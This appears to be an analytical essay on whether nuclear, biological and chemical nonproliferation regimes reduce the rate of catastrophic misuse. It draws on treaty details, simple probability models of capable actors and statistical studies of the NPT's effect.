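# Can nonproliferation regimes make catastrophic misuse of dangerous technologies rare without preventing it?

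## The claim and the regimes it concerns

Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons draw on ordinary science and industry. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for bombs, and a laboratory that studies a disease holds an organism that a weapons programme could use. Governments have mostly permitted the civilian technology and built nonproliferation regimes around it. These regimes are the treaties, inspections, export controls, norms and penalties that limit who can obtain a dangerous technology. The three main treaties are the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970; the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975; and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997.

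All three regimes have had failures. Five states had nuclear weapons when the NPT took effect, and nine have them today. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) describe two more failures in *Governing dual-use technologies*: the Soviet Union ran a covert biological weapons programme until 1991 despite belonging to the BWC, and Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining the CWC in 2013.

Defenders of the regimes reply that a regime shouldn't be judged by whether it stops everyone, because it can fail against some determined actors and still make catastrophic misuse less frequent. Misuse here means the deliberate use of a technology to cause mass harm. Their claim has two parts, and each needs its own proof. The comparative part is that the yearly rate of misuse, the chance that it happens in a given year, is lower with the regime than it would be without it. The absolute part is that the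 remaining rate is low enough to tolerate. A regime that halved an enormous risk would satisfy the comparative part and still leave people in great danger.

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), a paper on AI governance, makes a recent version of the claim, crediting the nuclear regime with holding proliferation far below the twenty to thirty or more nuclear-armed states that some models predicted would exist by the 1980s. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a ban on artificial superintelligence proposed by the campaigners at If Anyone Builds It, expresses the same idea as a probability. It cites the precedent of nonproliferation agreements and states that its measures "will reduce the chance of human extinction". The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that such an agreement could work without every country joining.

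Nuclear inspection is the clearest example of how an imperfect barrier might still make misuse rarer. Acton, in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, repeats a common comparison of inspections to burglar alarms rather than door locks. Inspectors cannot physically stop a government from taking its own uranium, but they can make early exposure likely, and a government that expects exposure and punishment may decide not to start a bomb programme. The Acheson-Lilienthal report of 1946, which informed the first American plan for controlling atomic energy, found "no prospect of security against atomic warfare" in agreements that relied on inspection. Acton points out that the report addressed only whether inspectors could prevent a bomb programme and left out whether they could deter one.

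### Three events and two kinds of actor

Arguments about whether regimes work often confuse three events: an actor acquires a capability, an actor attempts an attack, and an attack causes mass harm. The numbers for each can be very different. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) takes its baseline for judging whether AI helps non-experts plan attacks from POICN, a database of plots by groups and individuals. In POICN, radiological plots are those that would spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.

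| Type of plot | Plots with apparent intent to release an agent | Agent actually used | 100 or more casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 387 | 214 | 11 |
| Biological | 89 | 23 | 0 |
| Radiological | 42 | 3 | 0 |

More than half of the chemical plots ended in the use of an agent, but only about 3 percent caused at least a hundred casualties, so the number of plots is a poor proxy for the number of catastrophes. It is also a poor proxy for acquisition, because plots are counted on evidence of intent, whether or not the plotters ever had a working weapon. The zeros can also occur by chance. If each of the 89 biological plots had an independent 3 percent chance of causing at least a hundred casualties, there would still be about a one in fifteen chance that none of them did.

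States tend to stop at a different point, after acquiring a weapon but before using it. The Soviet biological programme employed more than 50,000 people and produced anthrax and smallpox in enormous quantities, yet Moscow never used that stockpile in war. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The NPT, however, restricts acquisition and has no article against use. Its preamble connects the two only by stating a belief that the spread of nuclear weapons "would seriously enhance the danger of nuclear war". Anyone who credits the treaty with averting catastrophe therefore has to defend that belief, as well as show that fewer states have the bomb.

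What a regime can do also depends on whether it faces a state or a nonstate group. Acton separates nonproliferation, which aims at states, from nuclear security, which aims mostly at groups and individuals. A state can develop uranium enrichment, though this would likely cost at least a few hundred million dollars. Most experts agree that a nonstate group could not make its own fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosion, so guarding and locking up existing stocks does much to keep such a group from building a bomb. The threat of punishment can deter a government, which has trade and alliances to lose. It means little to a suicidal attacker, though it may deter the people who finance one.

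The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) singles out biological and chemical weapons because their materials are relatively easy to obtain and information about them is widely available. It rates the danger of AI widening access to nuclear and radiological weapons as lower because the materials are so hard to get. For biological and chemical weapons, then, the capable actors, those able to carry out a catastrophic act if they chose, may include many people outside government.

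"Statistically improbable" can mean a low yearly rate or a low cumulative risk, which is the chance that an event happens at least once over a stated period. At a constant yearly rate of one in a thousand, the cumulative risk is about 1 percent over a decade, 10 percent over a century and 63 percent over a thousand years. A defender and a critic of the claim may therefore agree on the facts and differ only in whether they quote the yearly figure or the thousand-year one.

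### The treaties and their inspectors

The NPT's eleven articles, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, split its members into two classes. States that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 must not pass weapons on or help others to make them, and must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise never to make or acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear material. Any member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. No article sets a penalty for a breach. The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026), but India, Israel and Pakistan never signed. Diplomatic support for it is under strain. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear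 nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reported that a third review conference in a row had ended without agreement, and that a dispute over Iran was a major cause. The conference president called the failure "disastrous for this regime", although members still voiced general support for the treaty, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

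The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, using a system of accounting and inspection called safeguards. The accounting relies on the fact that the mass of each uranium or plutonium isotope stays the same outside a reactor. Inspectors measure what a plant holds and check for a gap between that amount and the previous inventory plus deliveries minus shipments. Even small amounts matter, because the agency puts the quantity from which it cannot rule out a bomb at roughly 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium. Acton writes that inspectors reach statistical rather than absolute confidence, because measurements carry errors and inspectors can verify only a sample.

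Material that a state never declared is harder to find. Iraq hid a weapons programme from the IAEA until 1991. The agency then drew up an Additional Protocol with wider rights of access, but states choose whether to adopt it, and by 2014 it was in force in 118 of the NPT's 184 non-nuclear-weapon states. More states have the basic safeguards agreement. By May 2023, 182 non-nuclear-weapon states had one in force and four did not, according to the Greek newspaper To Vima.

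When inspectors find a breach, the agency's 35-member Board of Governors can take the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. As Wasil and colleagues describe it, the agency can only supply information, and the Council decides whether to act on it. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* overstates the strength of this process by presenting it as automatic, with sanctions following "without requiring additional political negotiation". The Board first found North Korea in non-compliance in 1994, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

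The BWC forbids states to develop, produce, acquire, transfer or stockpile biological and toxin weapons, but it has no inspections. Members must report each April on matters such as their laboratories, biodefence programmes and disease outbreaks, and a support unit with three full-time staff helps manage the process. Experts began work on a verification scheme in 1991. The United States rejected the resulting proposal in 2001, arguing that a violator could still hide work in undeclared facilities. Enforcement therefore relies on national laws and on consultation among the members, which numbered 187 in 2024.

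The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons, and requires members to destroy any they have. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), carries out routine inspections and oversees the destruction of stockpiles. Any of the 193 members can also request a challenge inspection of another, carried out at very short notice. The accused state cannot refuse, though a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop it. Members can suspend an offender's rights, recommend sanctions or bring the case to the UN Security Council. They suspended Syria's rights in 2021, but Russian vetoes in the Security Council helped leave the case largely unresolved.

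### The tools

The regimes combine five tools. Prohibition makes an act a breach that other states can object to. Transparency measures are any declarations, inspections or monitoring that make hidden activity easier to detect, so other states are more likely to learn of a breach.

Supply controls are aimed at those who would break the rule anyway. The NPT bars its members from providing nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to produce it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under safeguards. In 2016, Acton counted only fifteen states operating plants for enriching uranium or for reprocessing, which separates plutonium from spent fuel. Even so, Iran, Pakistan and North Korea all run centrifuges based on secret designs taken illicitly from Urenco, a European enrichment company.

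A moratorium is a declared suspension of an activity, usually voluntary and without a fixed legal penalty. In 1976, President Gerald Ford announced one on reprocessing in the United States, hoping that other countries would show the same restraint. Jimmy Carter extended it indefinitely a year later.

Penalties range from lost membership rights to sanctions to military force. They matter even when nobody has to apply them, because even excellent detection would deter very little if governments expected no consequences. In Acton's account, deterrence depends on both how likely a government thinks it is to be caught and what it expects to happen if it is.

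### Doubts, and what would count as evidence

*Weapons of Terror* (2006), the report of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Commission led by the former UN weapons inspector Hans Blix, listed five weaknesses in the traditional responses to these weapons: lack of universality, withdrawal, inadequate verification, non-compliance and lack of enforcement. Defenders of the claim can concede all five, since the claim already allows for some failures. Other doubts are more damaging. States may join a treaty because they have already decided against the weapon, in which case the treaty changes nothing. Weapons of mass destruction may be so hard to make and deliver that misuse would be rare without any regime. Any yearly rate of misuse above zero leads to disaster if it continues for long enough. Sotos's *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) applies this argument to engineered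 pathogens. And money might do more good if spent on vaccines, detection and other forms of resilience, though a regime that slows the spread of a weapon also gives people time to build these defenses. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this time an adaptation buffer.

To find out whether the regime, technical difficulty or governments' own wishes kept the number of weapons states or attacks low, we need to compare that number with a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened without the regime. Old forecasts are usually used in its place. In the early 1960s Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, expected that eight more states might have nuclear weapons by 1973. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* gives his list: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four of the eight eventually built a bomb, including South Africa,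 which later dismantled its arsenal. So did Pakistan and North Korea, which were not on McNamara's list.

Fewer states acquired nuclear weapons than McNamara feared, but he may have misjudged Sweden or Australia. The treaty was also not the only change. The United States and the Soviet Union began to cooperate against the spread of nuclear weapons, and Acton describes them strong-arming reluctant allies into pledges. The treaty gave that pressure a legal form, and it is hard to say how much the pressure would have achieved without it.

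NPT members pursue nuclear weapons less often than non-members, but that could be a selection effect, in which the states that join a treaty are those least inclined to break it. The finding supports the claim only if it holds among states with similar motives and means. A case history supports the claim if it shows a leader delaying or dropping a programme because of inspections, blocked supplies or the fear of sanctions, and weakens it if the leader had already lost interest. Comparing the record of the CWC, which has an inspectorate, with that of the BWC, which has none, gives a rough test of what inspection adds. The technical-difficulty explanation can also be tested. If difficulty keeps misuse rare, misuse should become more common wherever a weapon gets easier to make and the controls stay the same.

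## Probability models: what a lower rate of misuse is worth

A regime that lowers the yearly rate of misuse may still leave a high risk over a century, or only a tiny one. Researchers can use probability models to estimate that risk, given assumptions about who could cause a catastrophe and how likely they are to do it. They can also estimate how much a reduction is worth, which depends heavily on whether the danger is steady, shrinking or growing, and on which actors the regime stops. The models can't show that a regime lowered the rate in the first place, because that requires historical and statistical evidence.

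### Capable actors and their yearly chances

The simplest model grew out of the Fermi paradox. If Earth is nothing special, there should be many other civilisations, yet astronomers have found no sign of any. In *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox*, Cooper (2013) proposed that any civilisation that can build rockets also has computers, which it will soon use to reverse-engineer its own genetic chemistry. On this account, some individual then designs a pathogen that kills everyone. Sotos generalised this idea into a formula that applies to any weapon.

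Suppose that E capable actors each have the same chance P of triggering a catastrophe in any given year, and that they act independently. A single actor gets through one year without doing so with probability 1 − P. Over y years, E actors have E × y such chances to cause a catastrophe, so the probability that none has happened by year y is

(1 − P)^(E × y)

Setting this to one half gives the median time to catastrophe, which is about 0.7 / (E × P) years when P is small. The 0.7 is the natural logarithm of 2, rounded.

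If 10,000 actors each have a one in ten million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the combined rate is about one in a thousand per year. That gives a risk of about 9.5 percent over a century and a median time of roughly 690 years until the first catastrophe. If a regime reduces the number of capable actors to 1,000, the risk over a century falls to about 1 percent and the median time rises to about 6,900 years. Making each of the original 10,000 actors ten times less likely to act has the same effect, because the risk depends only on the number of actors (E) multiplied by each actor's yearly probability of causing a catastrophe (P).

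Nonproliferation regimes limit the number of capable actors through export controls, guards on fissile material and inspections of nuclear plants, and they make a capable actor less likely to go ahead through norms and penalties against use. Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, calls these "N-limiting and P-limiting strategies", where N is the symbol he later uses for the number of actors, and credits them with containing the nuclear threat for 75 years. That is his judgement rather than a result of the model, and the formula would fit the same record if nuclear weapons had simply been hard to build.

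In the example, a tenfold cut in the rate produced almost a tenfold cut in the century's risk. Risk falls nearly in proportion to the rate only when the risk is small to begin with. At a yearly rate of 10 percent, catastrophe within a century is almost certain, and halving the rate to 5 percent still leaves a risk of more than 99 percent. In that case the regime delays catastrophe, raising the median wait from about six and a half years to thirteen and a half.

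The results also depend on how many people are capable of causing a catastrophe, and nobody has a good count. Sotos mostly assumes that each capable person has a one in a million chance per year of ending civilisation, a figure he thinks is probably too low. The median time to catastrophe is 251 years if the capable actors are the 2,755 people and families who had at least a billion dollars in 2021, but 3.8 years if they are the roughly 180,000 people who published five or more papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. On the larger count, civilisation would have had about a one in seven chance of lasting from the end of 2015 to the end of 2026. It did last, which suggests the estimate was too pessimistic, either because few of those scientists could make such a pathogen or because hardly any of them would.

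P also combines several factors that a regime might affect separately. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks into the number of actors, the number of attempts per actor, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per attack. In seven of its nine scenarios, the AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk, and all four factors contributed to the increase. The exact numbers are too uncertain to base decisions on, but the division is useful because reductions in separate factors multiply. A regime that halved the number of actors, the attempts per actor and the chance of success would leave one eighth of the original rate of successful attacks. The reduction would be smaller if the people who gave up were mostly those who would have failed anyway.

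### Rates that fall and rates that rise

In a 1945 speech about the atomic bomb, Bertrand Russell told the House of Lords that "it is not enough to make war rare". He argued that unless war was abolished, the cities would sooner or later be rubble. LessWrong's *vulnerable world hypothesis* reproduces the passage, and EA Forum's *Vulnerable world hypothesis* describes the speech as an early expression of the view that some technologies will destroy civilisation unless people take extraordinary precautions.

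The formula seems to support this. However small P is, the chance of survival falls towards zero over time if P and E stay the same. Sotos calculates that only one civilisation in 10^24 would be left after 80 median periods, because the population halves in each period. In the example with 10,000 actors, though, 80 median periods is about 55,000 years. The calculation would apply only if a regime held the rate steady for all that time, with no improvement in defences and no change in politics.

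Catastrophe is not inevitable if its yearly rate falls fast enough. A constant rate of 1 percent a year gives a cumulative risk of 63 percent over a century and practically 100 percent over a thousand years. If the rate starts at 1 percent and declines smoothly, halving every decade, the cumulative risk is only about 13 percent over all future time. The cumulative risk depends on the sum of the yearly rates, and it stays below 100 percent if that sum is finite.

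A falling rate does not always keep the cumulative risk from approaching certainty, however. Suppose that the rate again starts at 1 percent, but each halving takes twice as long as the one before: ten years, then twenty, then forty. The cumulative risk is then about 21 percent after a century, 37 percent after a thousand years and 68 percent after a million, and it keeps rising towards certainty. Russell's objection holds here too, although on a timescale that few governments would worry about.

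By this arithmetic, regimes are more valuable when they delay a catastrophe until something better can replace them. Say that vaccines, detectors and other defences will make a certain weapon almost harmless in fifty years. If the yearly rate until then is 1 percent, the chance of a catastrophe before the defences arrive is about 40 percent. A regime that cuts the rate to 0.1 percent lowers that chance to about 5 percent, and it can lapse without disaster once the defences are in place. Those fifty years would serve as Toner's adaptation buffer. If the defences never arrive, the regime only postpones the catastrophe.

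The opposite danger is that the number of capable actors grows. Shovelain and Turchin (2018), in *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, object that Sotos's constant E is unrealistic, because falling prices put dangerous tools in more hands every year. The formula needs only one change to allow for this. In place of E × y it takes the total number of actor-years, counting one for each year in which each actor is capable. If the number of actors starts at E₀ and doubles every d years, the total by year y is

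E₀ × d × (2^(y/d) − 1) / 0.69

Growth sharply reduces what a regime achieves by making each actor less dangerous. The rows below all start from 10,000 actors.

| Number of capable actors | Yearly chance per actor | Median time to catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 in 10 million | 690 years |
| Constant | 1 in 100 million | 6,900 years |
| Doubles every 10 years | 1 in 10 million | 56 years |
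| Doubles every 10 years | 1 in 100 million | 89 years |
| Doubles every 20 years | 1 in 10 million | 93 years |

A tenfold cut in P delays catastrophe by more than six thousand years if the number of actors is constant, but by only 33 years if that number doubles every decade. Slowing the growth so that the number doubles every twenty years gives a slightly longer delay than the tenfold cut. A regime for a technology that is getting cheaper therefore has to restrain the spread of the capability itself, because growth in the number of actors will soon offset the benefit of only discouraging its use.

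Shovelain and Turchin draw a more alarming conclusion. In their model, the number of actors doubles about every two years, and the risk goes from negligible to overwhelming within a "dangerous decade", which they thought could start as early as the 2020s. Their paper is an unfinished draft, and its equation mistakenly multiplies the final number of actors by the whole elapsed time, as if all of them had been there from the beginning. The curve they plot also grows faster than the doubling time they state. Their example starts with one actor who has a one in 100,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. Correcting both errors moves the median time to catastrophe in that example from about 17 years to about 29.

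The idea of a dangerous decade still holds after the correction. With any steady doubling, the cumulative risk climbs from 10 to 90 percent in about four and a half doublings, or nine years if each takes two. The two-year figure is the weak point because it comes from the price of computing and similar hardware, and cheaper equipment adds capable actors only if equipment was what they lacked. Many would also need tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing rather than from written instructions.

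### Actors who differ

So far every actor has had the same P. Real actors differ enormously, and a regime may stop mainly those with a low P. Suppose 990 casual actors each have a one in a million chance per year, and ten determined actors each have a one in a thousand chance. Removing all the casual actors would eliminate 99 percent of the capable actors but reduce the yearly rate by only 9 percent. Removing nine of the determined ones would reduce it by 82 percent.

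Sotos's rule for such mixtures is that only the sum of the actors' yearly chances matters, as long as none is above about 10 percent. An actor three times as dangerous as each of the others therefore counts as three actors. Above that level, one can still calculate the result exactly. If one of his 2,755 billionaires had a 15 percent chance per year instead of one in a million, the median time to catastrophe would fall from 251 years to 4.2.

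He uses the same arithmetic to argue that a hostile superintelligent AI would add little danger to a world where many people can already end civilisation. With 3,000 capable people at one in a million each, one more such actor shortens the median by 28 days. With 30,000 people, it shortens the median by less than seven hours. The argument assumes that those thousands of people exist. Where very few actors are capable, each one that a nonproliferation regime keeps out lengthens the median considerably. If only two equally dangerous actors exist, stopping one of them doubles the median.

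Sotos also says that spreading P around its mean lowers the chance of survival. This is correct when P varies between actors. If two actors each have a 10 percent chance of acting, there is an 81 percent chance that neither does. If one has a 20 percent chance and the other has none, that falls to 80 percent. The effect is far too small to notice when the chances are one in a million.

The remark fails when the spread reflects our ignorance of a single P that all the actors share. Suppose we think the yearly rate from all actors together is equally likely to be zero or 2 percent. The average is 1 percent, and a known rate of 1 percent would give a 37 percent chance of surviving a century. Averaging over the two possibilities gives 57 percent, because the safe case adds more to the chance of survival than the dangerous case takes away. Someone who plugs a best guess of P into the formula will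 therefore overstate the risk over a long period, and also the value of a regime. A tenfold cut in the rate raises the chance of surviving the century by 54 percentage points if the rate is known to be 1 percent, but by only 34 points in the uncertain case.

Independence is a further assumption that may not hold. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the chances of avoiding each possible outcome of an AI catastrophe generally can't be multiplied together, since the outcomes may overlap or share causes. The same applies to the chances that different actors refrain from misuse. If a hundred actors each have a 1 percent chance of acting in a given year and decide independently, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one acts. If they all respond to the same trigger, such as the outbreak of a war, and that trigger has a 1 percent chance of occurring that year, the chance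 that at least one acts is 1 percent.

Shared triggers make the world safer than the formula implies, but they also make reducing the number of actors less useful. Removing ninety of the hundred independent actors cuts the yearly rate from 63 percent to about 10 percent. If all hundred respond to the same trigger, removing ninety doesn't change the rate, because the remaining ten will still act. If that trigger is a war, preventing it would do more good than another export control.

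### When inspection deters

Inspection and penalties can reduce the chance that a government builds or uses a weapon by deterring it. Suppose a government expects inspectors to expose a secret bomb programme with probability q, and would suffer a penalty L if they did. The government would lose on average by cheating when q × L is greater than the expected gain from the programme.

If the government would keep everything it gained even after exposure, the expected gain is G. If exposure comes early enough to stop the programme, the government gains only when it escapes notice, so the expected gain is (1 − q) × G, and cheating is no longer worthwhile once q exceeds G / (G + L). With a penalty four times as large as the gain, the break-even chance of exposure is 25 percent if the government keeps the gain and 20 percent if it loses it. Inspectors who would miss seven out of ten secret programmes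 could therefore deter such a government from starting one.

This is the reasoning behind Acton's comparison of inspections to burglar alarms. The chance of detection also grows over time. If inspectors have a 10 percent chance each year of finding a hidden plant, and the programme takes ten years, they have about a 65 percent chance of finding the plant before the programme is complete.

The condition can fail if exposure does not lead to punishment. If other states impose the penalty in only half of the cases that inspectors expose, a government that keeps its gain will need to expect a 50 percent chance of exposure, instead of 25 percent, before it is deterred. A government may also want the weapon so badly that G exceeds any penalty others are prepared to impose. Then even certain exposure will not deter it, unless exposure also stops the programme.

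Better detection or higher penalties also deter the governments with the least to gain first, while more determined governments continue. A regime can therefore sharply reduce the number of secret programmes but reduce the danger much less, just as removing the 990 casual actors cut the yearly rate by only 9 percent.

### The apocalyptic residual

Some actors fall outside the deterrence condition because no penalty would stop them. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for actors who would destroy civilisation "even at high cost to themselves". Their motives might be hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity about what would happen.

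Bostrom asks what history would have been like if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. He partly credits treaties and other nonproliferation efforts for the fact that only nine states have nuclear weapons, but he thinks it was luck that real bombs turned out to be so hard to make. If they were easy to make, he thinks, a few hundred people, each acting alone, could destroy a few hundred cities.

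Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual from breaking the law, no global authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict, and people's motives vary widely. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop of more than 50 percent in global economic output lasting more than a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

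How much a small remaining rate of misuse matters depends on how much harm one act can do. Bostrom thinks most cities might well survive in a world where five semi-skilled people working for a year could make one small nuclear device. If the same effort could produce a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, he expects that civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

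This leads him to doubt that shrinking the residual would help much. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to it, which would be upwards of 8,000 people today. He estimates that halving their number would remove perhaps 5 or 10 percent of the risk from a technology that let individuals cause mass destruction. He expects so little because we have almost no idea whether it would take one such person or many thousands to devastate civilisation. Halving the residual helps only if the number needed lies between the old size of the residual and the new one. If that number could lie anywhere across three powers of ten, each equally likely, the chance of this is about 10 percent. Across six powers of ten, it is about 5 percent.

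In Sotos's model, by contrast, halving the number of actors halves the yearly rate. The two results are compatible. Bostrom asks whether a technology will ever lead to devastation if the world stays as it is, and when thousands of people could and would cause it, halving their number barely changes the answer. Sotos's formula also gives the time it takes. Halving the number of people who would act doubles the median wait, which helps a lot if defences are being developed but very little if the wait is a few weeks.

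Bostrom considers most of the tools of a nonproliferation regime and finds that none is a general solution. Controls on materials work well against some threats but are useless when the ingredients are already widely available. Deterrence fails against people who would attack even if they were certain to be caught. He thinks complete protection would require preventive policing thorough enough to intercept anyone who begins to prepare an attack, and a global authority that could make every state take part. He imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, while AI watches for suspicious behaviour. This would cost about $140 per person per year, a total of less than 1 percent of world economic output.

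The other objections to such a system are more serious than its financial cost. Bostrom concedes that it could entrench a despotic government, and he leaves open whether the benefits would outweigh that danger. Even if it wrongly flagged only one person in a thousand, it would flag eight million innocent people to find about 8,000 dangerous ones. His argument shows that ordinary nonproliferation measures will probably not be enough if a technology this easy to use and this destructive ever exists, but it doesn't show that one will.

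Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, replies that circumstances create the members of the residual, so it is not a fixed group. He thinks totalitarian rule is one of the main circumstances, which means mass surveillance could radicalise more people than it stopped. He names the effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. This example is fictional, so it doesn't show how common the effect is. In the model, if surveillance stopped nine attempts out of ten, the residual would have to grow tenfold to cancel the benefit.

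Ćirković also argues that deradicalising even part of the residual would be valuable because it would gain time, and that researchers should map which technologies are likely to be dangerous before anyone develops them. Bostrom would accept some of this, since he recommends slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. He adds that even a month's delay could matter if a technology carries a significant risk each month until defences are ready.

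Bostrom is also more hopeful about the first years of a dangerous technology, when it may still require specialised equipment and expert skill. If only biologists in a certain type of laboratory could use it, screening laboratory staff would noticeably reduce the risk. He suggests several measures, including strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention, checking the customers of biotechnology suppliers, and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies instead of letting anyone buy the machines. He warns that the protection would be partial and might be temporary.

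## Statistical studies of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Political scientists have compared states that joined the NPT with states that stayed out to test whether the treaty reduced proliferation. They have little data, because nearly every state joined and only a few ever tried to build a bomb.

### Who joins, and why

In *Universal Deterrence or Conceptual Collapse?* (2000), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that the treaty is a result of nonproliferation rather than its cause. A government with no interest in the bomb loses nothing by promising not to build one, and it gets help with civilian nuclear technology in return. A government that wants to keep the option open can stay out, as India, Israel and Pakistan did. If every state chose this way, no member would build a bomb, even though the treaty had not stopped any state from building one.

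This selection effect complicates research on any treaty. A treaty screens if it attracts states that would have complied anyway, and it constrains if it changes what its members do. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, examined governments' promise to the International Monetary Fund not to restrict ordinary international payments. Von Stein used a statistical method that allowed for unobserved reasons for signing and concluded that the promise itself did little to constrain governments.

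Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can screen and constrain at the same time, so evidence of screening doesn't show that a treaty has no effect. They also objected that von Stein's method relied on strong assumptions about the unobserved factors and might not converge on the right answer even with unlimited data.

The NPT may well both restrain governments that want the bomb and attract governments that don't. Bressler (2021), in *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, imagines three governments that all belong to the treaty. The first never wanted the bomb and joined gladly. The second wanted it but joined under pressure from its allies, and inspections and the threat of sanctions now hold it back. The third has nuclear ambitions but inherited its membership from earlier leaders, and it fears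 that leaving would reveal its plans. The treaty restrains only the second and third, but a dataset records all three as members. Researchers can't rely on governments to say which kind they are, because one that wants the bomb has good reason to hide it.

Studies that ignore this problem can easily mislead, and existing studies disagree. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu counted thirteen quantitative studies that included the NPT. Six found that membership was associated with less proliferation, while seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. This tally can't settle the matter, because the studies all drew on the same short history and the same few weapons programmes, so they can't be treated as thirteen independent tests.

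### Matching members with non-members

Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to deal with selection directly in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), which covers 1970 to 2000. Bressler, who doubts that statistics can settle the question, calls it the most advanced attempt so far. The study treats each country in each year as a separate observation, so Egypt in 1975 and Egypt in 1976 count as two country-years.

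They first estimated how willing each government was to accept a commitment like the NPT. They inferred this from its record on about 280 other treaties, much as political scientists infer a legislator's views from a voting record. States that ratify similar sets of treaties probably have similar preferences, so they could use a state's record to estimate how likely it was to ratify the NPT.

They then paired country-years inside the treaty with country-years outside it. The two states in a pair should have had about the same estimated chance of joining and similar values on the model's other variables. A later difference in their behaviour is therefore less likely to come from a difference in what they originally wanted.

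Finally, Fuhrmann and Lupu fitted logit models to the matched data. A logit model estimates how much each variable changes the odds of an outcome (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). The table shows their estimates for a state with rivals and the means to build a bomb. The second row uses a broader measure that counts any nuclear weapons programme.

| Outcome in a given year | Outside the treaty | Inside the treaty |
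|---|---|---|
| State is pursuing nuclear weapons | 6.65% | 1.14% |
| State has a nuclear weapons programme | 15.00% | 1.42% |

In these data, membership is associated with about 85 percent lower odds of pursuing nuclear weapons. The size of the difference depends on which programmes researchers count and when they think each one began and ended, which is often uncertain because governments keep the programmes secret. When Fuhrmann and Lupu used Singh and Way's list of programmes instead, the odds were 91 percent lower; with Jo and Gartzke's list, they were 61 percent lower.

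Treaty members are less likely to pursue nuclear weapons on all three lists, but the size of the difference depends on the list. If a non-member's probability of pursuit is 6.65 percent, a 91 percent fall in the odds leaves a member at about 0.6 percent, while a 61 percent fall leaves it at about 2.7 percent, more than four times as high.

### Years of pursuit and new programmes

Fuhrmann and Lupu's outcome counts every year of an ongoing bomb programme, so one that lasts thirteen years appears in the data thirteen times. The 6.65 percent figure for states outside the treaty is therefore not the yearly chance that such a state will start a programme. Compounding the yearly figures over thirty years would give an 87 percent chance of a programme outside the treaty and 29 percent inside, and both results would be wrong.

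We can use the estimates to calculate how many years of pursuit to expect. For example, ten states with rivals and the means to build a bomb add up to 200 country-years over two decades. They would spend about 13 of those country-years pursuing nuclear weapons if they were outside the treaty, and about 2 if they were inside it.

Those 13 years could all belong to one state, which would mean one new programme in about 188 country-years when one could have started, or a yearly chance of about 0.5 percent. They could also belong to several states that tried briefly and gave up. The estimate is the same either way, so it can't show whether the treaty stopped programmes from starting or made them end sooner.

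Counting every year as a separate observation also overstates the amount of evidence. Whether Pakistan was pursuing a bomb in 1985 depended heavily on whether it was in 1984, so thirteen years of one programme give much less information than thirteen separate programmes would.

As a rough calculation from these estimates, suppose twenty states with rivals and the means to build a bomb spent thirty years outside the treaty. Together they would spend about 40 country-years pursuing weapons, compared with about 7 if they had all been members. If a typical programme lasts ten years, that is about four programmes outside the treaty and fewer than one inside.

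On these assumptions, the treaty prevented about three programmes, some of which would have failed anyway. That would be a considerable achievement, but it would explain only part of the gap between today's nine nuclear states and the twenty to thirty or more that some models predicted. The effect could be larger if the treaty also restrained states that never joined, which a comparison of members with non-members can't detect.

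### What matching can miss

Matching removes only the differences that researchers can measure, so Fuhrmann and Lupu tested how strong an omitted influence would have to be to account for their results. Their two thresholds were 3.4 and 6.7, where a higher number means that only a stronger influence could overturn the finding. Bressler takes this to mean that the bias would have to be quite large.

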